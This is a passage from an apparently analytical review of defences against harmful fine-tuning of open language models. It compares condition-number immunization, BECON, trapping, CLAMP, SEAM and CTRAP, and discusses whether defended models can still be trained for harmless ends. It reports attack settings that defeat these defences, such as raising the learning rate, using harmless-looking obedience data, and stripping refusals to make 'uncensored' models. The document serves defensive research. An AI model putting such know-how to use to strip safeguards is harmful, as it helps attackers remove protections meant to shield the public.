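| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2, 65.0 |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8, 82.8 |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8, 83.2 |

The condition numbers moved in the intended direction in every case, and new last layers learned to recognise cars more slowly on the immunized networks than on any of the alternatives tested. ResNet18 lost three to six points of accuracy on its original task, which is a failure of stability, while ViT gained slightly.

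The protection this gives depends on the attacker's budget. By the formula above, the number of steps needed in the flattest direction grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$, so multiplying $\kappa$ by 2.4 would make the attacker train about 2.4 times as long. The best result in the table would make them train about 21 times as long. Casper and colleagues estimated that thousands of fine-tuning steps on a language model may cost tens of dollars, so even training 21 times as long might cost the attacker only hundreds of dollars.

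The method has not carried over to language models. Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to Llama-2-7B and tested it in a fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful. Its harmfulness scores on three customer tasks were 38.6, 38.0 and 27.8, slightly worse than the 36.3, 34.6 and 23.9 with ordinary safety training. They had a competing method to promote, but they also give a theoretical reason why the condition number alone might not be enough.

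### Why a narrow valley can still be quick

The convergence formula sets an upper limit on the distance between the current weights and the best possible weights for the attacker. Even if that limit shrinks slowly, the actual distance may shrink quickly. The attacker also does not need the best possible weights, only a low enough loss on harmful answers.

The two-weight example shows the difference. Keep the curvatures at 10 and 0.1, so that $\kappa = 100$, and the learning rate at 0.1. Compare two starting points with nearly the same loss:

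| Starting point $(w_1, w_2)$ | Length of the gradient | Loss at the start | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), on a steep side of the valley | 10.0 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (0, 10), on the valley floor | 1.0 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.09 | 0.67 |

When the attacker starts on the steep side, one step removes 99% of the loss. The second weight hardly moves, but it contributed almost nothing to the loss. When the attacker starts on the valley floor, ten steps remove less than a fifth of the loss. The condition number is 100 in both cases, so the attacker's progress must also depend on how steep the loss is at the starting point.

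Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the loss, which is more useful to a defender because it says how much harmful loss must remain. For one step, with a lowest possible loss of zero, the limit is

$$\mathcal{L}_{t+1} \;\ge\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^3 \mathcal{L}_t \;-\; \Big(\eta - \frac{1}{\kappa\,\sigma_{\max}}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\Big)\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_t\|^2$$

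The limit holds when $\kappa$ is above 2 and the learning rate is between $1/(\kappa\,\sigma_{\max})$ and $2/\sigma_{\max}$. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term close to the current loss. The second term subtracts an amount that grows with the square of the gradient's length. On the valley floor, the limit guarantees a loss of at least 4.75 after one step, and the true value is 4.90. On the steep side, the limit is about −5, which is uninformative because the loss can't be negative. The defender therefore needs a large condition number and a small gradient on harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues call an area with small gradients a plateau.

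A small gradient could also mean that the model has already finished learning the harmful task, because the gradient is also small near a minimum of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by continuing to train the model on refusals while they flatten the harmful loss around it. Before any attack, their defended model had a harmfulness score of 0.67, compared with 0.81 for the model with ordinary safety training, so the flat region does correspond to safe behaviour.

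### How BECON works

BECON, Nguyen and colleagues' method, adds three terms to ordinary safety training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-min}} - \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cn-max}}$$

The alignment loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The plateau loss measures how far the loss on harmful answers falls when the defender takes a hypothetical step of fixed length $\rho$ in the direction of harmful training. The fall is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient, so minimising it flattens the loss on harmful answers near the released weights. Examples whose loss changes most under the hypothetical step count for more.

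The other two terms are meant to raise the condition number. Computing it exactly is impossible for a large language model, so BECON uses a rough substitute. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as an estimate of curvature. Training then makes the shortest of these gradients shorter and the longest longer.

Lengthening a gradient on harmful data seems to work against the plateau term, which shortens gradients. In the main experiments, the plateau term had a weight of 5 and the other two terms had weights of 0.1, so flattening may account for most of the defence's effect. Nguyen and colleagues measured a rising condition number during preparation, but only for one small component of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

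They also tested the parts of BECON separately, again with harmful examples making up a fifth of the customer's data. The scores measure how harmful Llama-2-7B was after fine-tuning on three customer tasks.

| Defence | Film reviews | News articles | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Condition-number terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Plateau term only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
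| Both (BECON) | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The results on mathematics fit the theory well, because the condition-number terms achieve little alone but a lot when combined with the rest of the method. On the other two tasks, the terms alone do almost as well as the whole method. This counts against the claim that a large condition number also needs a plateau, though the terms may protect the model in some way that has little to do with the true condition number.

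### BECON under harder training

In the more demanding test, the attacker has the weights and uses only harmful data. The next table gives harmfulness scores after five epochs at different learning rates, with one random seed. Booster is an earlier defence whose main term closely resembles BECON's plateau term.

| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
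| 0.00001 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.00005 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.5 | 34.3 |
| 0.0001 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 47.9 |
| 0.0005 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| 0.001 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 56.2 | 54.5 |

BECON works very well at the two lowest learning rates, but raising the rate fivefold, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, takes its score from 1.0 to 34.3. At the two highest rates, all four defences score nearly the same. BECON's lead over Booster is also small, and when Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of epochs instead of the learning rate, Booster was slightly better in five of six cases. They did not include an undefended model in these comparisons, so it is unclear whether scores in the fifties mean that the defences had failed completely or still helped a little.

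Part of the explanation may be that the theoretical bounds assume plain gradient descent on all the data at once, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, whereas the attacks used AdamW. This standard training algorithm adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean a small step.

Most of their attacks trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. When they trained all the weights on 100 harmful examples, BECON's score stayed below 6. But the highest learning rate they tried in that test was 0.00001, and BECON had also done well at that rate in the main test.

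The results on unfamiliar data are better. When the harmful tenth of the customer's data in the fine-tuning service came from a different collection, BECON scored between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary safety training. This is some evidence that the defence generalizes, though making only a tenth of the data harmful is a mild attack.

BECON also slowed the relearning of dangerous knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues first used negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the selective defences that Yi and colleagues had criticised, to suppress a model's knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. The model then scored 26% on a multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. After three epochs of retraining on the suppressed material, the model with NPO alone scored 51%, while the model with NPO and BECON still scored 26%. When the retraining used 60 examples, the scores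 were 63% without BECON and 36% with it. So a selective defence need not fail as fast as Yi and colleagues observed, although the 36% score shows that the model with BECON was regaining some of the knowledge.

In the earlier results for ability at release and after harmless training, ordinary users of a BECON model lose a few points on some tests. Preparing the model took 5.7 hours, about twice as long as TAR or RepNoise, but the defender has to do it only once.

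### Traps for longer attacks

Flattening the loss landscape around the released weights protects only that area. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, objects to condition-number methods because conditions that favour the defender at the start may not last once training begins. It proposes shaping the landscape so that harmful training gets stuck in a dip where the harmful loss is still high. Unlike the trap in CTRAP, this one is meant to stop the model from learning the harmful task without making it lose its other abilities.

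To create the dip, the defender simulates several steps of harmful training and limits how much the loss falls over them, using the local shape of the landscape to set the limit. The paper also introduces a measure called Relative Fine-Tuning Deviation, which assesses whether the protection persists based on how fine-tuning affects the model. This is more appropriate than a condition number, which describes the landscape before the attack, because a defence with an impressive condition number can still fail after a few hundred steps. Across several pretrained models and datasets, the trap did better on this measure than methods based only on curvature, and it preserved accuracy on the original task.

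Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, go further. Their method, CLAMP, aims to make each step of harmful training smaller than the one before, so that the attacker's total progress has a limit however long they train. Suppose the first step moves the weights by 0.1 and each later step is at most 0.9 times as long as the previous one. The whole attack can then move them by at most

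$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 1$$

If every harmful model lay further away than training could move the weights, the attacker would never reach one. This comes closer to strong resistance than any other defence in this group. But the training steps shrink only locally, so the limit on distance holds only while the weights stay in the region the defender has shaped. A larger learning rate or different data could take them out of that region.

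### Whether the rest of the model survives

A defence that resists harmful training without collapse should leave a model that is still good at harmless tasks after the attack. Few of these papers test for this, and the four conditions in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* do not require it.

Zheng and colleagues report the model's accuracy on harmless tasks at release and how quickly it learns harmful ones. They do not test its accuracy after training on a new harmless task. They don't need to measure harmless performance after harmful training, because their attacker trains only a new last layer and the original classifier works exactly as before. That guarantee depends on the restriction on the attacker and does not hold if someone trains the whole network.

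Nguyen and colleagues report all four measurements for BECON except performance on harmless tasks after purely harmful training. For TAR and RepNoise, they report only harmfulness. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability after attacks on models including TAR, but used it to decide which attacks to count.

The trapping paper's abstract claims resistance and accuracy on the original task. The CLAMP paper's abstract claims both, plus the ability to learn harmless tasks. Neither abstract mentions how well the model performs harmless tasks after harmful training. A model that barely learns from harmful data would plausibly also forget little, but a low harmfulness score cannot establish this.

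### Slower harmful training, but no strong resistance

Methods that only slow training down cannot be strongly resistant, even in theory. In the two-weight example, an attacker who starts on the valley floor needs about 35 steps to halve the loss. If the defender raises the condition number from 100 to 1,000 by making the flat direction flatter, halving the same starting loss takes about 350 steps. An attacker who can run ten times as many steps cancels this improvement. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Rosati and co-authors, *Limits of convergence-rate control for open-weight safety*, as showing that defences based purely on curvature have fundamental limits.

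CLAMP's limit on total progress would avoid this problem if it held against attackers the defender had not anticipated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They examined CLAMP, Zheng and colleagues' method and two defences for image generators, IMMA and MIMA. The tests covered four image-recognition tasks and the imitation of five artists' styles, with further tests of CLAMP on three language models. In each test, they changed one thing the defender had assumed about the attack: the harmful data, the training settings or the exact starting weights.

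These changes substantially weakened the protection. In many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an undefended one, and in some it learned at least as quickly. Chris Thomas co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced CLAMP, so the CLAMP result is not fully independent, but researchers seldom have a motive to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own work.

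Li and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, meaning that each defence had adapted to the particular attack it was prepared against. They did not test RepNoise, TAR or BECON, but BECON's sharp loss of protection at higher learning rates and RepNoise's dependence on the random seed are consistent with this explanation.

No method in this group has shown more than weak resistance. The best are still useful to a company that runs its own fine-tuning service, because it can restrict customers to the learning rates and dataset sizes at which a defence such as BECON works. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no such restrictions, and a fivefold increase in the learning rate defeated BECON on Llama-2-7B within five epochs.

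## The first reason: keeping harmless training possible

Reason (A) is that some defenders may want people to be able to train the model for harmless ends. This can look like a matter of convenience, but *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also contains a security argument for it. If nobody can train a defended model, Rosati and colleagues expect strong social pressure to "non-maliciously undo defenses". Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

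1. Much of an open model's value lies in adapting it to new purposes.
2. If a defence prevents this, people with harmless aims will remove it or press the developer for an undefended version.
3. Attackers can use the undefended versions too.

If all three hold, a defence that blocks every kind of training may protect people less than a weaker one that lets harmless training through.

### How much people adapt open models

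*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counts more than two million public models on the company's site, and more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The company has an interest in promoting open models, but the benefits it describes are plausible. Governments can train a model on local data under their own laws, and training for a single task often closes much of the performance gap between a small model and a large one.

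However, counts of derived models overstate how many people need a trainable model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) classes a model as derived if someone made it by training another model further, merging it with others or quantizing it. Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer, and it normally requires no training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants at the time. Five were fine-tuned models and the other 13 were quantized copies, which people could have made just as easily from an untrainable model.

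Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models and found about 191,000 recorded links between a model and a version fine-tuned from it. The true number is probably higher, because uploaders choose whether to record these links and companies keep many of their models private. According to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), just 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80% of all fine-tuned models. If the developer of one of those 52 made the next version untrainable, many people would notice at once.

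### Whether harmless users would remove a defence

Nobody has measured how people react to an untrainable model, because no popular open model is known to have such a defence. The closest evidence concerns licences. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the licence too, including its ban on sexually explicit uses. Laufer and colleagues found that when a model derived from Gemma has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a restriction. They found the same shift towards looser terms across the site, and concluded that the pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

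This shows that many people ignore restrictions on open models, but it is weak evidence that they would remove a technical defence. Changing a licence label takes one line of text, while removing a good defence would take skill and computing power. Some uploaders may also change the label by accident. About 30% of derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated.

Someone who can't train a defended model also has the easier option of using a different one, which puts pressure on the developer. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop improving their models quickly lose users to those who don't. If a company's model were the only one on the market that nobody could adapt, the company would have a strong commercial reason to drop the defence or publish an undefended version alongside it. The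 security argument may therefore hold even if most hobbyists switch models instead of breaking defences.

### How far altered copies spread

The third premise has the best support. Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face in February 2024 and found 267 "uncensored" models, usually ones whose refusals someone has removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The two counts aren't comparable, because 10a Labs used dozens of search terms, went through the pages of known producers and had GPT-5 sort the results, but its own data show clear growth. Producers published about 89 original models a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to a single command, and about 338 a month afterwards.

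Other counts differ because researchers define "uncensored" differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The most downloaded is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without safety training, so the total isn't limited to copies altered to remove that training.

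Most people who use an altered model do not have to alter it themselves. Three accounts on Hugging Face made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and other users had turned one producer's 192 models into roughly 1,800 copies. Deleting an original does not delete its copies. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models. The number of new projects rose as the models became available through Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command, but did not track the number of models produced. So if one person removed a defence and published the result, everyone else could probably use it with very little effort.

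The users are also a mixture. 10a Labs classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, which means they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model for its commercial service, and other people made 73 compressed copies of the model. At least one of the 77 projects that use this model or the company's service is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for cybercriminals.

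Most of these people wanted a model that does not refuse, which is different from wanting one they can train. The figures show how an undefended model would spread once it existed, but not how likely harmless users are to create one. If someone made a copy trainable for a harmless project, it might still refuse harmful requests when an attacker downloaded it, but those refusals would be little protection because harmful fine-tuning quickly undoes ordinary safety training.

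### Objections to requiring trainability

Strong resistance may be possible only in untrainable models. That is a good reason to leave trainability out of a definition, but it does not show that an untrainable model would do more good in practice, because a defended model protects only to the extent that people use it in place of an undefended one. The objection is more serious if untrainable models become so common that users have no alternative.

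Cryptography may offer a middle course. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* mentions cryptographic methods that would prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. A developer could then let a hospital train the model and refuse a fraudster. But someone would have to assess every applicant, and an approved user could leak a trainable copy. A fine-tuning service offers much the same control without releasing the weights.

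A deeper objection, from Yi and colleagues, is that a model's general adaptability also lets it relearn harm easily. This would make reason (A) self-defeating if every kind of learning depended on the same ability. But a defence only needs harmful and harmless data to push the weights in different directions. Zheng and colleagues achieved this with linear models, and BECON slowed harmful training while impairing harmless learning only slightly.

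Wang and colleagues looked for such a difference in Llama-2-7B. They computed gradients on 100 batches of harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails and 100 batches of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the undefended model the two groups overlapped, while in the SEAM model they pointed in opposite directions. The plot leaves out the dimension in which the groups differ most, because they were already separate there in every model, so it understates how distinct the two kinds of data are before any defense is applied. It shows that a defender can increase the separation, at least for these two datasets. It doesn't show whether the same would hold for harmless data that resemble harmful data, such as a toxicology course.

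Harmless-looking data can also serve a harmful aim. In work that Rosati and colleagues review, researchers removed safety training by fine-tuning on dialogues in which the assistant promises complete obedience. Others did the same to GPT-4 with about 100 harmless instructions. The makers of some early uncensored models used ordinary instruction data after deleting the refusals. A defence that permits all harmless training would permit these runs too.

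The framework does not handle this case well, because it sorts datasets into harmful and harmless before training begins, and these datasets contain nothing harmful. A defender can instead count a dataset as harmful if a model trained on it starts to help with harm. This fits the framework's principle that the defender decides what counts as harm. A test of trainability should then measure harmfulness after harmless training as well as performance on the new task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness under SEAM was 4.0 after training on Alpaca alone, about the same as before, but nobody had chosen those instructions to weaken the model.

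Finally, a defender may consider some domains too dangerous for any training. Rosati and colleagues suggest that developers might want to prevent training in health, law, finance and military applications, even when the aim is not explicitly harmful. Many people would accept an untrainable model if nothing else could prevent training for biological weapons design.

These cases would create different amounts of social pressure, because the pressure depends on how many harmless users a restriction affects. Very few people have a legitimate reason to train a model on making pathogens more dangerous, so blocking only that subject would create little pressure. Blocking health would affect hospitals, medical researchers and companies worldwide. Blocking all training for the sake of biosecurity would affect everyone who wants to train the model, so a defender who does this should expect the most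 demand for undefended versions.

### Harmless training with SEAM and CTRAP

Reason (A) is a good argument against untrainable models, but Rosati and colleagues use it against self-destruction, and self-destructing models can often learn harmless tasks well. Wang and colleagues trained a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B and the undefended model on four harmless tasks. Yi and colleagues trained CTRAP versions of three models on three of the same tasks and compared them with versions that had received only ordinary safety training. The next table gives accuracy after this training, with Yi and colleagues' results averaged over their three models.

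| Task | SEAM (%) | Undefended (%) | CTRAP, average (%) | Ordinary safety training, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of film reviews (SST2) | 94.4 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Topics of news articles (AGNEWS) | 89.7 | 90.0 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 17.3 | 18.8 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.7 | 40.4 | not tested | not tested |

The largest loss for SEAM is 1.5 points, in mathematics, and CTRAP's averages are all within a point of the comparison. Results for individual models varied more. In mathematics, the CTRAP version of Qwen2-7B scored 57.5 against 60.5, while that of Gemma2-9B scored 53.8 against 50.7. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so chance could easily produce a gap of three points. NPO, one of the selective defences that Yi and colleagues criticised, averaged 44.5 in mathematics, so a defender who cared only about trainability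 might choose it over CTRAP, but it gave little protection against 500 harmful examples.

These results weaken reason (A) as an objection to collapse. In SEAM and CTRAP, the model collapses only if the fine-tuning is harmful, so a customer who trains it to sort news articles still gets a working model. A defender could therefore accept every premise of the social-pressure argument and still choose a self-destructing model.

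This was harder to see when Rosati and colleagues wrote their paper, because the model in their small trial failed at harmless training too. Wang and colleagues have since shown that a model can collapse under harmful training and still learn harmless tasks.

The remaining objection is that the defence could make mistakes. Suppose a harmless dataset pushes the weights in a direction that the defence treats as harmful. An immunized model would fail to learn the task, while a self-destructing one would also lose its other abilities. A user who still has the original file loses one training run either way, and complete collapse is easy to notice. A partial collapse would be worse, because the model might seem fine on the new task but be less reliable at everything else, and the user might not find out until after deploying it. Reason (A) therefore still counts against a collapse defence if such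 mistakes are common, and four standard tasks are not enough to show that they are rare.

### Why a few standard tasks are not enough

Trainability is a claim about any harmless dataset, so the number of tasks tested matters. If a defence prevented learning on half of all harmless tasks, a tester who picked four at random would still have a one in sixteen chance of seeing all four succeed. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 60 successes in a row. Even a 5% failure rate would matter, because it would have meant more than 9,500 failures among the fine-tuned models that Laufer and colleagues recorded.

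These tasks also aren't a random sample, because researchers choose ones that other researchers have used. All of them are far from anything harmful. The users most likely to trigger a collapse by mistake are those with harmless reasons to work with sensitive material, such as poison-control centres, content moderation teams, security engineers and crime novelists.

Some of the tasks also leave little to learn. A chat model can usually tell a good film review from a bad one before any further training. Suppose it already gets 90% right and training raises this to 94%. A completely untrainable model would stay at 90% and look only slightly worse than the rest in a table of final scores. Mathematics is more informative because the scores are low and the model has to write several correct steps. But scores of 17.3 and 18.8 may mean that neither model learned much.

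Final scores also don't show how fast a model learned. Yi and colleagues trained every model on the same 500 examples for 20 passes, or 1,000 steps, so the comparison is fair at that point. But a model that was far behind after 200 steps might have caught up by the end. In that case, its users would have paid for the extra training, and people with less money or data would have got a worse model.

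SEAM's defender also uses the Alpaca dataset to supply the harmless gradient when preparing the model. Stable results after training on Alpaca alone are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would respond to training on other people's datasets.

Wang and colleagues ran one test close to the boundary between harmful and harmless data, training the SEAM model and an undefended model on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with answers from GPT-5-mini. The SEAM model's wrongful refusals of safe requests fell from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests. The undefended model's wrongful refusals fell from 24% to 14%, but its refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 100% to 90%. The SEAM model's general ability score rose slightly, from 50.8 to 52.4. It evidently learned something from sensitive data without collapsing, and it kept more of its safety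 training than the undefended model did.

This is the best evidence for SEAM's trainability, but the training was gentle. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They class harmful training with LoRA among the weaker attacks, which SEAM resists without collapsing. Since even harmful data might not have triggered a collapse under these settings, the test can't show that SEAM would distinguish sensitive data from harmful data under stronger training.

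### A better test of trainability

A better test would follow Rosati and colleagues' advice to choose tasks that models do badly before training, such as some of those in GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks. The tester would then compare how much each model improves. One way to do so, which is an addition to their framework, is to divide the defended model's improvement by the undefended model's:

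$$R(t) = \frac{g\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}\big) - g\big(M^*_{\theta[0]}\big)}{g\big(M_{\theta[t]}\big) - g\big(M_{\theta[0]}\big)}$$

Here $g$ is accuracy on the new task and $t$ is the number of harmless training steps, which is the same for both models. An $R$ of 1 means the defended model has gained as much as the undefended one, and 0 means it has learned nothing. In the film review example, the untrainable model is only four points behind, but $R$ is 0. The measure is unreliable when the undefended model hardly improves, because the denominator is then close to zero. This is another reason to choose tasks with plenty to learn.

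The tester should calculate $R$ at several points during training. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Harmless training steps | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 100 | 42 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 78 | 41 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 82 | 80 | 0.97 |

The defended model seems as trainable as the undefended one after 2,000 steps, but after 500 steps it has made only half as much progress. It would therefore fail the trainability condition unless the defender tolerated a long delay.

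Each model should also get the same number of attempts to find a good learning rate, because users adjust their settings. A defended model that learns well at a low rate but collapses at a higher one is still usable, but its users need to know the limit. This matters for SEAM because its Llama-2-7B model survived harmful training at a learning rate of 0.00005 but collapsed at 0.0001. Testers could run harmless training at both rates, with all weights trainable, to see whether the higher rate damages the model.

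The set of tasks should include several kinds that the defender never used in preparing the model, and some that resemble the harmful data without being harmful. The lowest values of $R$ matter more than the average, which can hide a few complete failures. After each run, the tester should also measure general ability, to detect a partial collapse, and harmfulness, to see whether harmless training has weakened the refusals. These tests need no new methods. They mainly require compute, since sixty tasks at 500 steps each come to 30,000 steps per model for each learning rate.

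## The second reason: a model that still works after harmful training

SEAM and CTRAP mostly leave harmless training intact, so reason (A) does not rule them out. They conflict with reason (B), which requires a model that keeps working after harmful training. Rosati and colleagues state reason (B) in half a sentence and give no argument for it. The argument and four cases below are not from their paper.

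A defence built into the weights can respond only to the training data and settings, not to who is doing the training. If a clinic, someone whose data was sabotaged, a safety researcher and a fraudster all trained on the same harmful passages at the same learning rate, the weights would change in the same way. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can ask who its customer is, but a defender who publishes the weights has to choose one response for everybody. The merit of (B) therefore depends on who would be helped or harmed by the model's collapse.

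### The clinic

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its records to draft discharge letters. Some of the records describe overdoses, self-harm or the contents of street drugs. The clinic means no harm, and may not know that such passages would count as harmful by the standard of the defender's data.

Even fairly mild passages can count as harmful. One of the harmful test questions that Yi and colleagues print is what LSD is made from, which a pharmacist or an emergency doctor might well ask. After harmful training, five comparison models answered it, and all five answers carry labels for drug abuse and weapons. The CTRAP model began with part of the drug's chemical name and then repeated "error".

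If the model collapses, the clinic loses and nobody benefits, because there was no attacker to stop. A model that resists the harmful passages but keeps working can still write the clinic's letters. It would presumably learn little from the overdose records, which may be the ones the clinic cares about most, but a model that is weak on one kind of record is far more useful than a broken one.

The clinic can limit its loss by starting again from the original file. But training on the same records would cause the same collapse, so somebody has to work out which passages are responsible. Unlike a fraudster who has read about the trap, the clinic probably doesn't know what went wrong.

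Collapse also has an advantage here, because it is easy to notice. An undefended model trained on the same records might lose its refusals and give patients dangerous advice with no outward sign that anything had changed, whereas anyone would notice a discharge letter that repeats "error" forty times. A clinic could reasonably prefer complete collapse to an undefended model, so (B) is convincing only if the alternative is a model that resists harmful training and keeps working. The closest evidence that such a model is possible comes from BECON, which still learned school mathematics when a quarter of the data was harmful.

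### How much harmful data it takes

How often a collapse defence would hurt a clinic depends on how much harmful data triggers the collapse. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful pairs into Alpaca's ordinary instructions and trained SEAM and an undefended Llama-2-7B on the mixture at a learning rate of 0.00005. The last row of the table comes from their attack with harmful data alone at the same learning rate.

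| Harmful share of the data | Harmfulness, undefended (%) | General ability, undefended (%) | Harmfulness, SEAM (%) | General ability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.2 | 4.0 | 51.5 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 53.2 | 5.5 | 52.6 |
| 20% | 76.6 | 51.5 | 9.5 | 50.8 |
| 100% | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |

When 20% of the data was harmful, SEAM kept harmfulness at 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and scored 50.8 on general ability. That score is only 0.7 points lower than after training on harmless data alone, a smaller difference than the usual variation between repeated runs of the purely harmful attack. Wang and colleagues describe a graceful loss of ability as the harmful share grows, but ability hardly falls at all up to 20%. In these runs SEAM behaved like an immunized model, so the clinic would still have had a working model.

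Wang and colleagues ran the mixed test only at a learning rate of 0.00005, so it is unclear what training data that is one-fifth harmful would do at 0.0001, where the trap works fully.

Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into film reviews. Their plots show CTRAP's effect building up quickly with purely harmful data, more slowly with mixed data and not at all with harmless data. The plotted collapse loss moves the opposite way from its definition in these plots too, so they are weaker evidence than SEAM's ability scores, but the two defences agree that collapse depends on the dose. These are the harmfulness scores when a quarter of the data was harmful:

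| Model | Ordinary safety training (%) | Booster (%) | CTRAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28.4 | 19.4 | 3.3 |

Yi and colleagues don't report accuracy on film reviews for the mixed runs, so CTRAP's low scores could come from models that work and refuse or from models that repeat "error". The difference would matter a lot to a customer.

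Booster is not designed to make a model collapse, yet it did slightly better than CTRAP on Llama-2-7B and nearly as well on Qwen2-7B. A defender who insisted on (B) would lose little protection on those two models at this dose, but on Gemma2-9B Booster did sixteen points worse. Collapse has a clearer advantage under heavier attack. After training on 500 purely harmful examples, Llama-2-7B scored 68.4 with Booster and 30.7 with CTRAP.

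This pattern is the best argument against worrying about the clinic. Innocent trainers mostly have a little harmful material among a lot of ordinary data, while a fraudster can train on harmful data alone. If a model collapses only after training on a lot of harmful data, a defender could make it self-destruct for fraudsters while mostly sparing innocent trainers like the clinic.

### Large specialist datasets

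The argument from dose may fail for a trainer with a large specialist dataset. In SEAM's mixed test, the harmless four-fifths of the data came from Alpaca, the same dataset that helped build the trap. That data may have been repairing the ability that the harmful fifth was damaging.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter. It extends the first-order approximation behind SEAM and does not come from Wang and colleagues. Let $p$ be the harmful share of the data, $g_a$ the gradient on harmful data, $g_b$ the gradient on general harmless data and $g_c$ the gradient on the trainer's own harmless data. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the general harmless loss by about

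$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\,\big[(1-p)\; g_c \cdot g_b \;+\; p\; g_a \cdot g_b\big]$$

Suppose every gradient has length 1, $g_a \cdot g_b = -0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The next table compares a trainer whose harmless data resemble the general data ($g_c \cdot g_b = 1$) with one whose harmless data barely resemble them ($g_c \cdot g_b = 0.1$). A positive number in the table means the model is losing general ability. All the numbers are invented.

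| Harmful share | Change per step, general data | Change per step, specialist data |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.100 | −0.010 |
| 5% | −0.091 | −0.006 |
| 20% | −0.064 | +0.008 |
| 100% | +0.080 | +0.080 |

The harmless part of each step outweighs the harmful part until the harmful share reaches 56% with general data, or 11% with specialist data. At a harmful share of 20%, a model trained with specialist data loses ability a tenth as fast as under purely harmful training. Collapse would therefore take about ten times as many steps, but a hospital with 100,000 records would easily train for that long.

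The approximation holds only near the released weights, but some of SEAM's results agree with it. Slow damage does add up. At a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate in the mixed test, 12,500 steps of purely harmful training brought general ability down to 25.7, about the level of guessing. When Wang and colleagues kept all the harmful data and added only a weak pull towards Alpaca, ability after the attack rose just slightly, from 42.7 to 44.6. Harmless data seems to protect the model when there is enough of it to outweigh the harmful data.

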